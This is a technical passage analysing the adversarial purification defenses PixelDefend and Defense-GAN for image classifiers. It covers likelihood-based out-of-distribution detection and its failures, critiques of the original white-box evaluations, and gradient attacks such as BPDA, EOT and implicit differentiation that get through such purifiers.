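| ResNet, FGSM training and PixelDefend | 88% | 68% | 69% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
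| ResNet, FGSM training and adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% | 70% | 81% | 80% | 70% |

The PixelDefend abstract reports that accuracy on the strongest attack improved from 32% to 70%. Adversarial training on BIM, the best of the other defenses, reached 32%. Adversarial training on FGSM combined with the adaptive version of PixelDefend reached 70%. PixelDefend alone, with an ordinary ResNet, reached 46%, and adversarial training on FGSM alone reached 0%, so the two methods work much better together than either does alone. Song and colleagues suggest that purified images still carry some of the perturbation, and that an adversarially trained network tolerates it better.

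PixelDefend reduced the ordinary ResNet's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%, nearly doubling its error rate. In the adaptive combination, accuracy fell only from 91% to 90%.

The comparison with feature squeezing shows which results depend on the PixelCNN. Feature squeezing uses a median filter, which does not model what photographs look like, yet it nearly matched PixelDefend against DeepFool and equalled it against Carlini-Wagner. Both attacks look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so slight smoothing may be enough to undo them. The FGSM and BIM results are better evidence for the density model, because PixelDefend scored 46% against both while feature squeezing scored 20% and 0% respectively.

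PixelDefend did worse against larger changes. When the attacker's budget rose to 16, the same as ε_defend, the ordinary ResNet's lowest accuracy with PixelDefend fell to 24%. PixelDefend did better on Fashion-MNIST. At a budget of 25, it raised the ordinary ResNet's lowest accuracy from 0% to 74%, but reduced its clean accuracy from 93% to 88%.

Song and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but all of them ignore the purifier and are therefore oblivious.

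### Is a probable image a natural one?

PixelDefend assumes that a more probable image is more natural. Song and colleagues tested this only by comparing clean images with altered copies. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues compared different kinds of image in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained three types of density model, including a PixelCNN and Glow, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then measured the probability the models assigned to SVHN's photographs of house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can compute exact densities.

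All three models assigned higher probability to the house numbers (SVHN) than to the images they had trained on. Under Glow, SVHN averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.464. When Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits averaged 1.833 and clothing 2.958. Images of a single colour were the most probable of all, at 0.589 under the CIFAR-10 model. The effect persisted throughout training, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't remove it. Song and colleagues had used house numbers as their example of images outside a training distribution.

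Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to variance. A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose a model has correctly learned a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If other data have the same mean and variance s², their average log density under the model is:

−½ log(2π) − s²/2

This is highest when s = 0 and every data point sits at the mean. SVHN has similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 but varies less around them, so it "sits inside" CIFAR-10. The explanation also predicts that moving all pixels towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and this happened for both datasets. The derivation covers only a restricted type of flow, and the effect in the PixelCNN is reported but not derived.

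Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, offer an explanation that covers both types. They compressed images from twelve datasets with ordinary lossless compressors and compared the file sizes with the likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was stronger than −0.9, so compressed file size predicts most of the variation in the likelihoods.

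Serrà and colleagues measured how well likelihoods from PixelCNN++, one of their models, separate CIFAR-10 images from other images. Song and colleagues had adapted the PixelCNN++ code for PixelDefend. The score is the chance that the model assigns a random outside image a lower likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column uses a corrected measure, which subtracts the image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood.

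| Outside images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA faces | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Single flat colour | 0.006 | 1.000 |

The correction fixes the worst failures but hardly helps with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are as complex as CIFAR-10's and differ only in subject matter.

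A model that fitted its training data perfectly could make the same mistake. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of some other images and m the model:

E_P[log m] − E_Q[log m] = KL(Q ‖ m) − KL(P ‖ m) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and KL measures how badly the model fits it. For a perfect model, KL(P ‖ m) is zero, but the model still assigns higher probability to the other images if they are simpler than the training images by enough that H(P) − H(Q) exceeds KL(Q ‖ m).

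Kim and Yoon then added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, which Glow's likelihoods had failed to pick out. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, the likelihoods separated the two datasets almost perfectly. The pictures still showed house numbers, so the model must have been responding to the noise.

This reconciles the later findings with Song's. An adversarial perturbation, like random noise, adds fine detail that the PixelCNN cannot predict, which lowers the image's probability. House numbers have less detail than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the model gives them a higher probability. Likelihood therefore distinguishes an image from a perturbed copy of itself reasonably well. But the p-value compares different images, so an attacked photograph with little detail could easily rank above an unattacked one with more.

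An attacker can also target the likelihood directly. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked Glow with a perturbation budget of 8. They raised the negative log-likelihood of a frog photograph from 1.6 to 150, and in a separate attack they lowered that of a random-noise image to only 4.2. In a Gaussian model, which they also analysed, a step of length ε from the mean in a direction where the data have variance λ lowers the log-likelihood by ε²/(2λ). The drop shrinks as the variance grows, so an attacker who moves only in directions where the data vary widely would be hard to detect.

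### What lies at the peak?

Purification moves an image towards higher probability, but an image can be too probable to be natural. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the region of highest density from the typical set, where nearly all samples fall. The two can be far apart in high dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the density is greatest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about √3072, or 55, away from it. The log density at the centre is higher than at a typical sample by about 0.72 bits per dimension. The paper's typicality test therefore flags images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

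The images that real models rate most probable are unnatural. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the most probable images under several diffusion models and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) reports that the most probable photographs had a plain blue background and a very small object. Among handwritten digits, the most probable were 1s, because 1s look so much alike.

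The limit ε_defend keeps PixelDefend from reaching such an image, but each greedy step still favours the most predictable value. This probably removes some detail, which may account for part of the seven-point drop in accuracy on clean images.

### Likelihood and purification since 2025

Researchers are still trying to make likelihood work as a test. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several attempts, including ratios between models and corrections for complexity and typicality, and criticises them all for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) looks at separate layers of a flow model instead, and finds that partly trained models mostly do better than fully trained ones. *PRADA* (2025), which detects images made by autoregressive generators, also treats raw likelihoods as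 unreliable and instead uses a ratio of probabilities calibrated for each generator.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) classifies images with a newer kind of autoregressive model, which predicts an image from coarse to fine instead of pixel by pixel and can still compute a likelihood. The paper does not use the model to purify images.

*NAPPure* (2025) still describes purification as moving an image towards higher density, but adds that most methods now estimate the density with diffusion models rather than models such as PixelCNN. *PurSAMERE* adds noise to a candidate image, uses a trained network to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the candidate. It then searches near the input for the image with the smallest average error. As the noise shrinks, this search favours local peaks of a smoothed version of the density. The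 paper warns that simply following the density's gradient can end at a saddle point or at a flaw in the learned model, which is similar to the problem that made L-BFGS-B fail.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) may describe the method closest to PixelDefend's prediction of one part of an image from another. Its network hides some patches of an image and fills them in from the rest. Perturbations too faint to see spoil the reconstructions by changing which visible patches the network relies on, and the purifier adjusts the input to reduce that change. Dou and colleagues report state-of-the-art results under adaptive attacks on four datasets, but they also trained the purifier for the best versions with the classifier's loss, so those versions depend on the classifier.

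### Why Song and colleagues expected an end-to-end attack to fail

Song and colleagues considered an attacker who targets the purifier and classifier together, and gave three reasons to think adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find.

The first came from an experiment in which they wrote out all the purification steps as one long differentiable network and ran BIM on it. The network was so deep that the gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. Because the attack had no gradient to follow, its failure isn't evidence about whether adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues later got around the vanishing gradients and broke the defense. The attack also took about ten hours to process 100 images, but six minutes per image would not deter a determined attacker.

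PixelDefend also argued from the failure of L-BFGS-B that if gradient methods cannot find more probable images, gradient-based attacks should struggle too. However, an attacker only needs to find an input that the classifier gets wrong after the greedy procedure has run, which doesn't require solving the defender's optimisation problem.

Finally, PixelDefend argues that the PixelCNN and the classifier have separate parameters and are trained separately, so the direction that makes an image more probable should have little to do with the direction that makes the classifier fail, and fooling both at once should be harder. This is the only one of the three arguments that concerns whether adversarial examples exist, but its premise also supports the opposite conclusion. If the two directions are perpendicular, a small step towards misclassification leaves the probability unchanged to first order.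 Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The attacker would face a conflict only if the direction that fools the classifier also sharply lowered the probability, and separate training doesn't cause that.

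## How does Defense-GAN project an image, and what did its tests show?

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the most similar one that a GAN's generator can produce. A GAN does not assign probabilities to images, so Defense-GAN chooses by similarity alone, whereas PixelDefend searches for a more probable image. In the original tests with attacks made on a substitute classifier, Defense-GAN corrected the classification of most attacked MNIST images but far fewer Fashion-MNIST images. Samangouei and colleagues also reported that it withstood white-box attacks, but their figures suggest that those attacks did not take the projection into account.

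### Searching for a latent code

Given an image x and a trained generator G, the defense searches for the latent code z whose output is closest to x:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² over z

No formula gives the answer directly, so Defense-GAN approximates it:

1. Draw R latent codes at random.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance. The generator's parameters stay fixed and only z changes.
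3. Keep the code z\* whose output is closest to x.
4. Give G(z\*) to the classifier in place of x.

With step size η, each step is:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖₂²

The update rule in the Defense-GAN appendix has a plus sign before η, which would move the output away from x. This must be a misprint, and *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) gives the same update with a minus sign.

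The random starts matter because gradient descent only makes changes that reduce the distance between the generated image and the input. If the input is a 4, a search that starts from a code for a 9 may stop at the 9 most like the input, because every small change to that code increases the distance.

MagNet's autoencoder computes its hidden representation in a single pass, while Defense-GAN searches for one. Samangouei and colleagues consider this the most important difference between the two defenses. Defense-GAN's output also always lies in its generator's range, whereas MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder had enough capacity to copy its input. According to Chen and colleagues, the version of Defense-GAN that Athalye and colleagues attacked used 128 latent numbers. Its generator's range therefore has at most 128 dimensions in MNIST's 784-dimensional space, so it cannot reproduce most changes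 to the pixels.

The same three researchers, Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), had used this kind of search in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks* to reconstruct an image x from a small number of noisy measurements y = Ax + ζ, where A is a known matrix and ζ is noise. They minimise ‖A·G(z) − y‖₂² plus a penalty on the length of z. If A leaves the image unchanged and the attacker's perturbation replaces ζ, the first term becomes Defense-GAN's objective. Unlike measurement noise, however, the perturbation is designed to fool a classifier. Defense-GAN also drops the penalty, which had kept z close to the codes the generator receives in training.

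### What ideal training would guarantee

Samangouei and colleagues chose a Wasserstein GAN because ordinary GANs are hard to train. Its generator and discriminator D compete over this objective:

minimise over G, maximise over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The first average is over real images and the second is over generated ones. If D's output cannot change faster than the image does, the maximum equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

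A one-dimensional example shows the advantage. Suppose all the real data lie at 0 and all the generated data at θ. The discriminator of an ordinary GAN can separate them perfectly whether θ is 5 or 0.1, so its best score is the same in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which falls as the generator improves. Stable training matters for the defense because a generator that never learned some style of digit cannot reproduce it, so projection would damage clean images of that style. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a badly trained GAN would hurt accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and that GANs were still difficult to train.

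Their theoretical support is a theorem by Kabkab and colleagues. If Gₜ is the generator after t steps of training, then under ideal conditions:

E[min over z of ‖Gₜ(z) − x‖₂] → 0

The average is over images from the training distribution. The proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Under these conditions, the distribution of generated images converges to that of real ones, so some latent code exactly produces each real image in regions where real images are reasonably common. Kabkab and colleagues concede that the conditions "may be too strict in practice".

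The proof also assumes that real and generated images both have a probability density over the whole pixel space. If G maps k latent numbers smoothly to n pixels and k is smaller than n, its outputs have zero volume in that space, so they have no such density. The manifold hypothesis implies the same for natural images. The theorem would therefore need a different proof to apply to Defense-GAN.

Even if the theorem holds, it covers only the best latent code for a clean image, which L steps of gradient descent may not find. For an attacked image, perfect training and a perfect search guarantee only that the projected image is within twice the perturbation's length of the original. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4, so the projected image may be up to 16.8 away. An all-black image and an all-white image are only 28 apart, so an image of a different digit could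 easily satisfy the bound.

### Attacks made on a substitute

In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute classifier and ran FGSM on it at ε = 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues paired each of four target classifiers with each of two substitutes, and used L = 200 and R = 10 throughout. They trained each target either on the original images or on the generator's reconstructions. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the eight pairs.

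| System | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, clean images | 96.2% to 99.7% | 74.7% to 93.5% |
| No defense | 21.3% to 80.5% | 20.7% to 51.3% |
| Defense-GAN, classifier trained on reconstructions | 88.4% to 93.6% | 37.2% to 58.6% |
| Defense-GAN, classifier trained on originals | 88.9% to 93.2% | 41.9% to 60.8% |
| MagNet | 46.3% to 75.7% | 30.2% to 54.8% |
| Adversarial training on FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 11.2% to 98.4% | 26.2% to 77.9% |

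On MNIST, Defense-GAN was much more consistent than the alternatives. Adversarial training beat it on four of the eight pairs but failed badly on one of the classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training won on six of the eight pairs, although it had the advantage of training on the same kind of attack. For the MagNet comparison, Samangouei and colleagues designed the reformer themselves and tested it against perturbations 30 times larger than the FGSM budget in Meng's MNIST tests.

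The budget of 0.3 affects the two datasets differently. On MNIST, rounding pixels to black or white would undo much of a change this large, so success there doesn't require a good model of digits. On Fashion-MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues found that a budget of 0.3 made the clothes hard even for people to recognise, so some of the failures there may not count as adversarial examples. With L = 400 and a smaller budget of 0.1, Defense-GAN reached 88.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 98.6% on MNIST.

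### How many steps and starts?

Samangouei and colleagues varied L and R separately, using one classifier and FGSM examples made with one substitute model at ε = 0.3. These tests show more about how the projection works than the main results do. The first table shows accuracy with R = 10 and a classifier trained on reconstructions.

| Steps L | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
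|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 51.2% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

Accuracy on clean images keeps rising with more steps. On MNIST, accuracy under attack levels off at around 400 steps and is clearly lower at 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues explain that with too many steps, the output also reproduces some of the adversarial noise. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack peaks later, at 800 steps, and the drop after that is within the reported margin of error.

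A linear approximation shows why stopping early can help. Near the current code, suppose that moving z by one unit in some direction changes the image by σ units. After L steps, gradient descent has reproduced this fraction of whatever part of the input lies in the corresponding image direction:

1 − (1 − 2ησ²)^L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2ησ² is 0.02 for a direction that changes a digit's shape and 0.0005 for one that adds faint texture. After 400 steps, the output contains nearly all of the input's shape but only 18% of its texture, which rises to 55% after 1,600 steps. The extra steps are harmful if the attacker added the texture, but on a clean image they restore real detail. Defense-GAN therefore depends on stopping the search early as well as on the limits of the generator's range.

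The number of starts has an even larger effect. These MNIST figures are for L = 100:

| Starts R | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

With one start, the system misclassified almost 30% of clean digits because the search stopped in the wrong place. The same generator gave close to 100% accuracy with 20 starts, so the generator was not the cause. If every start had the same independent 70% chance of success on every image, two starts would give 91% accuracy and five would give 99.8%. The measured figures are lower, so some digits must be much harder to find than others.

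Defense-GAN's accuracy under attack was 94.6% with twenty starts of 100 gradient steps each and 92.1% with ten starts of 200, although both use 2,000 steps in total. Extra starts probably help the search find the right digit, while extra steps mainly improve the match to a digit it has already found.

Extra starts also add little time, because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. At L = 50, reconstruction averaged 0.137 seconds with one start and 0.209 with twenty. The time grows roughly in proportion to L, so the main setting of 200 steps and ten starts would take about 0.68 seconds, more than twice as long as PixelDefend needed for a CIFAR-10 image. Samangouei and colleagues consider this acceptable for most applications.

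The Defense-GAN paper acknowledges that the choice of L and R is critical and may be hard to make without knowing the attack. On MNIST, for example, the best L is about 400 against this attack but higher without an attack. This weakens the claim that Defense-GAN works against any attack without assuming a particular one.

They also expected that a good generator would make it unnecessary to retrain the classifier, because reconstructions would look almost the same as the originals. This was nearly true on MNIST. On clean Fashion-MNIST images at L = 200, however, a classifier trained on reconstructions scored 91.5% and one trained on the originals scored 83.7%, so the reconstructions must have differed from the originals in ways that affected the classifier. The 96.4% in the table for 1,600 steps is also higher than the best undefended accuracy in the main tests (93.5%). This is odd because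 a projection cannot add information about the class to an image, and the paper does not explain it.

### Detecting attacks by distance

The distance left after the search can also serve as a detector. The defense flags an image as attacked if:

‖G(z\*) − x‖₂² > θ

This is MagNet's reconstruction test with a generator in place of the autoencoder. Samangouei and colleagues tested it on clean images and copies attacked with FGSM, and measured how many attacks it caught at each false-alarm rate. It worked well on both datasets when L and R were large, especially R. A poor search leaves even a clean image far from its reconstruction, so clean and attacked images are hard to tell apart.

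Small perturbations were difficult to detect without many false alarms. The squared length of an FGSM perturbation on MNIST is at most 784ε², which is about 71 at ε = 0.3 but only about 8 at ε = 0.1. The reconstruction error of clean images stays the same, so smaller perturbations are harder to distinguish from it. The tests did not include an attacker who tries to keep the distance between an image and its reconstruction small, and this distance would be zero for an adversarial image inside the generator's range.

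### The white-box results

Samangouei and colleagues also report accuracy against three attacks they call white-box: FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and RAND+FGSM. RAND+FGSM first changes every pixel by 0.05 in a random direction, then runs FGSM with the remaining budget of 0.25. On MNIST, Defense-GAN's accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9%, while the undefended classifiers scored between 1.7% and 33.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy under FGSM and RAND+FGSM was between 62.9% and 89.6%.

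They also tested Defense-GAN on classifiers that predicted a person's gender from CelebA photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With L = 200 and only two starts, accuracy was between 90.3% and 92.8% under the FGSM attacks and between 74.7% and 82.1% under Carlini-Wagner. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the Carlini-Wagner attack removed a large part of the classifiers' advantage over chance. The paper has no results for CIFAR-10, and the defense later proved hard to extend to more varied images.

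The white-box results look suspicious beside the black-box ones. Both Defense-GAN columns below use MNIST, ε = 0.3, L = 200, R = 10 and classifiers trained on reconstructions.

| Classifier | No defense, substitute FGSM | No defense, white-box FGSM | Defense-GAN, substitute FGSM | Defense-GAN, white-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.3% to 63.4% | 21.7% | 91.4% to 93.1% | 98.8% |
| B | 21.3% to 28.2% | 2.2% | 88.4% to 90.6% | 95.6% |
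| C | 66.5% to 80.5% | 33.1% | 92.2% to 93.6% | 98.9% |
| D | 39.3% to 46.4% | 3.8% | 91.6% to 92.7% | 98.0% |

An attacker who knows the classifier does far more damage than one who has to use a substitute when there is no defense, but the reverse is true with Defense-GAN. The gap is wider on Fashion-MNIST, where classifier A kept 87.9% accuracy against the white-box attack but at most 58.6% against attacks built with a substitute. Since extra information cannot hurt a competent attacker, the white-box attacker must have used it poorly.

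### The argument from unrolling

Samangouei and colleagues attribute the white-box results to the difficulty of computing a gradient. The generator and the classifier are ordinary networks, but the search for z\* lies between them and the image. To differentiate through the search, an attacker has to unroll it, treating its L steps as L layers of one long network.

Let Zₜ be the matrix of derivatives of zₜ with respect to the pixels of x. For a single start, differentiating the update rule gives:

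Zₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Zₜ + 2ηBₜᵀ,  with Z₀ = 0

Here Bₜ holds the derivatives of the generator's output with respect to the latent code, and Hₜ the second derivatives of the squared distance, both evaluated at zₜ. The attacker needs Z_L, which depends on every earlier step. Samangouei and colleagues argue that the calculation becomes increasingly prohibitive as L grows. Chen and colleagues agree that unrolling every step is impractical even at about 50 steps, and add that the gradient is likely to vanish over that many. They used a different gradient estimate to attack Defense-GAN.

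As with PixelDefend, the argument concerns one way of searching for adversarial examples, and doesn't show that there are few of them to find.

As evidence for the claim, Samangouei and colleagues report that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with L = 25 to 98.8% with L = 200. They attribute the rise to the longer loop being harder to attack. A simpler explanation is that 25 steps are too few to reconstruct the digits well. In their test of L on a different classifier, accuracy on unattacked images rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range.

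### Did the attacks go through the loop?

The Defense-GAN paper says that a white-box attacker can compute gradients on both the classifier and the defense, but it doesn't describe how its attacks handled the 200-step search, which its appendix calls hard to differentiate. Giving the attacker the random starting codes made little difference to the results, even though the codes should help an attacker who differentiates through the search. They would be useless to an attacker who ignores it.

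The instructions for the published code list only the same three attacks for the white-box tests. In *whitebox.py*, from the code for the 2019 follow-up defense Inv-GAN, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner use the gradients of the classifier alone, and the program then projects the finished adversarial image. A separate option uses BPDA to take account of the projection. If the 2018 tests worked the same way, their FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks were oblivious, which would explain why they did so little damage. The later code doesn't prove that the 2018 tests worked this way.

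FGSM would have been a poor test even with the correct gradient. It takes one large step and relies on the system being almost linear over that distance, but Samangouei and colleagues describe Defense-GAN as highly non-linear. The output can also jump when a small change to the image changes which of the R starts gives the closest reconstruction. RAND+FGSM has the same weakness because it only adds a random step before the single gradient step.

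The Carlini-Wagner attack is much stronger, but *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that it needs many iterations and a slow search for its weighting constant c. The Defense-GAN tests fixed c at 100 and ran only 100 iterations, with a learning rate of 10. Carlini and Wagner had used 10,000 iterations against MagNet, and the Inv-GAN code has a default learning rate of 0.2.

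The results without a defense confirm that the attack was weak. It left two of the undefended MNIST classifiers with 14.1% and 12.6% accuracy, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own version had succeeded on every undefended MNIST image in their MagNet tests. Withstanding an attack that fails even on some undefended images doesn't show that Defense-GAN is robust. Athalye and colleagues' attack on the whole system was far more effective.

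## How does an attacker get a gradient through the projection?

In the original tests of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, most attacks did not account for the purifier, and the one attack Song ran through it returned the images unchanged. To do better, an attacker needs to know how a small change to the input changes the classifier's output after purification. The attacker can differentiate every step of the purifier, replace its derivative with a simple approximation, or calculate the derivative from the condition that a projection satisfies. Athalye and colleagues broke PixelDefend using the approximation.

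### Obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking means that a defense has no useful gradients for building adversarial examples. A network can learn it by accident in training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defense makes masking unavoidable, and they found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, because the defense contains an operation with no derivative or is numerically unstable.
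- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defense makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that feeds each output of a network into its next run.

Purifiers can have all of these problems. PixelDefend sets each pixel value to a whole number, so a tiny change to the input often doesn't change the output at all, and it sets 3,072 values in sequence. Defense-GAN starts from random codes and takes 200 steps of gradient descent.

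None of this removes any adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues point out that a classifier can easily be made non-differentiable, without changing any of its predictions, by having it output only its top class. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the damage the worst perturbation within the budget would do minus the damage the attack does. A defense can score well because even the worst perturbation does little damage or because its obscurity is high, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

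Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

### Unrolling the loop

The most direct method is to unroll the purifier and backpropagate through every step. This takes a lot of memory because the intermediate results of each step must be stored. For diffusion purifiers, *LoRID* (2024) reports that storage is proportional to the number of images, the number of steps and the size of the network. For Defense-GAN, an attacker would have to store 200 passes through the generator for each start. An attacker can save memory by storing only some of the steps and recomputing the others when needed. *DiffAttack* (2023) backpropagates through diffusion purifiers one segment at a time to save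 memory.

The length of the loop also affects the size of the gradient. Suppose, for simplicity, that the image and the latent code are single numbers. Let h be the curvature of the squared distance and η the step size. A change in the image affects every step of the search, and each later step multiplies that effect by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.1, 100 steps shrink an effect to about 0.00003 of its original size. If the search spends 100 steps in a region where ηh is −0.1, the effect grows almost 14,000-fold.

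Shrinking does not have to ruin the attack, however. For constant h, the recurrence for Defense-GAN's derivative adds up to:

dz_L/dx = (2b/h) · (1 − (1 − ηh)^L)

This approaches 2b/h as L grows if the search converges smoothly, because the last steps still count in full. The attacker can therefore ignore the early steps.

Chen and colleagues built their attack on Defense-GAN this way. They find z\* with an ordinary optimiser, take five steps of gradient ascent away from it, descend back to it, and differentiate only through that descent. In the formula above, five steps recover 41% of the full derivative if ηh is 0.1 and 97% if it is 0.5, so a larger step size helps. They choose the largest one that still leads back to z\*.

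### BPDA

BPDA avoids differentiating the purifier at all. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier. In its simplest form, the attack works like this:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image x to get g(x).
2. Run the classifier on g(x), and compute the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to g(x).
3. Apply that gradient to x, as if the purifier had not been there, and clip the result to the budget.
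4. Purify the new x from scratch and repeat.

In symbols, the attacker uses this approximation:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

A purifier g should return nearly the same image it receives, so g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues therefore approximate its derivative with that of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If g(x) is not close to x, the attacker can instead use any other differentiable function that resembles the purifier. Because the gradient is approximate, each step is slightly wrong, and BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

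The substitution must apply only to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend's purifier on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was completely ineffective. That version leaves out the purifier, so it is an oblivious attack.

BPDA is still in use. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes it as a popular attack on diffusion purifiers, whose exact gradients take a lot of time and memory to compute. The paper also notes that the identity approximation ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient.

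Even when g(x) ≈ x, the derivative of g can be very different from the identity. Rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 levels moves it by at most half a level, but the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Here the identity is more useful than the true derivative, because the output rises with the input over a range of several levels. A smooth projection has a useful derivative that differs from the identity, so BPDA discards useful gradient information by replacing it.

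### EOT and random starts

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) to fool classifiers from many viewpoints at once. They optimised the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle over random angles, distances and lighting. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

The same method works for a purifier with random starts. Let r stand for the random codes. The attacker maximises the average loss over r, and since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, k fresh draws give an estimate:

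∇ₓ E[J(f(g(x, r)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(f(g(x, rᵢ)), y)

The random error falls as 1/√k, but each draw requires another run of the purifier. An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA by using the identity approximation in each term.

The attacker has to sample the defense's random choices again at every step. One of the nine ICLR defenses resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. By using new patterns at each step, they reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

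Averaging cannot correct a derivative that is wrong in every draw. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a diffusion purifier that runs an optimisation, warns that a test with many EOT samples can still be misleading if the attack doesn't differentiate through that optimisation. The optimisation steps use a gradient, so the exact derivative involves second derivatives. Attack code that treats the inner gradient as a constant omits these, so the attack is no longer truly white-box.

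### The exact derivative of a projection

Implicit differentiation gets the derivative from the end point of the search alone. Chen and colleagues give the general formula, and the version below writes it out for Defense-GAN's squared distance. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of G at z\*, with one row per pixel and one column per latent number. At a minimum, no small change to the code reduces the distance, so:

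Jᵀ(G(z\*) − x) = 0

This must remain true when x changes slightly and z\* moves with it. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives:

(JᵀJ + S) · dz\*/dx = Jᵀ,  where S = Σᵢ (Gᵢ(z\*) − xᵢ) · ∇²Gᵢ(z\*)

S combines the curvature of the generator range with the distance between the image and its projection. If the matrix in brackets is invertible, the derivative of the projected image is:

dG(z\*)/dx = J(JᵀJ + S)⁻¹Jᵀ

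When G(z\*) is close to x, S is close to zero and the derivative is approximately J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, which is P, the orthogonal projector onto the tangent space. *Orthogonal Invariance and Identifiability* (2013) proves more generally that wherever the projection onto a well-behaved set is differentiable at a point of the set, its derivative there is the projector onto the tangent space. *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of the Projection onto Differentiable Manifolds* (2018) derives the correction for curvature at points off the manifold.

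For a point at distance ρ from the centre of the unit circle, JᵀJ is 1 and S is ρ − 1, so the derivative is P/ρ. At the attacked point (1.1, 0.1), ρ ≈ 1.105, so projection shrinks small moves perpendicular to the radius by about a tenth. Halfway to the centre, where ρ = 0.5, it would double them.

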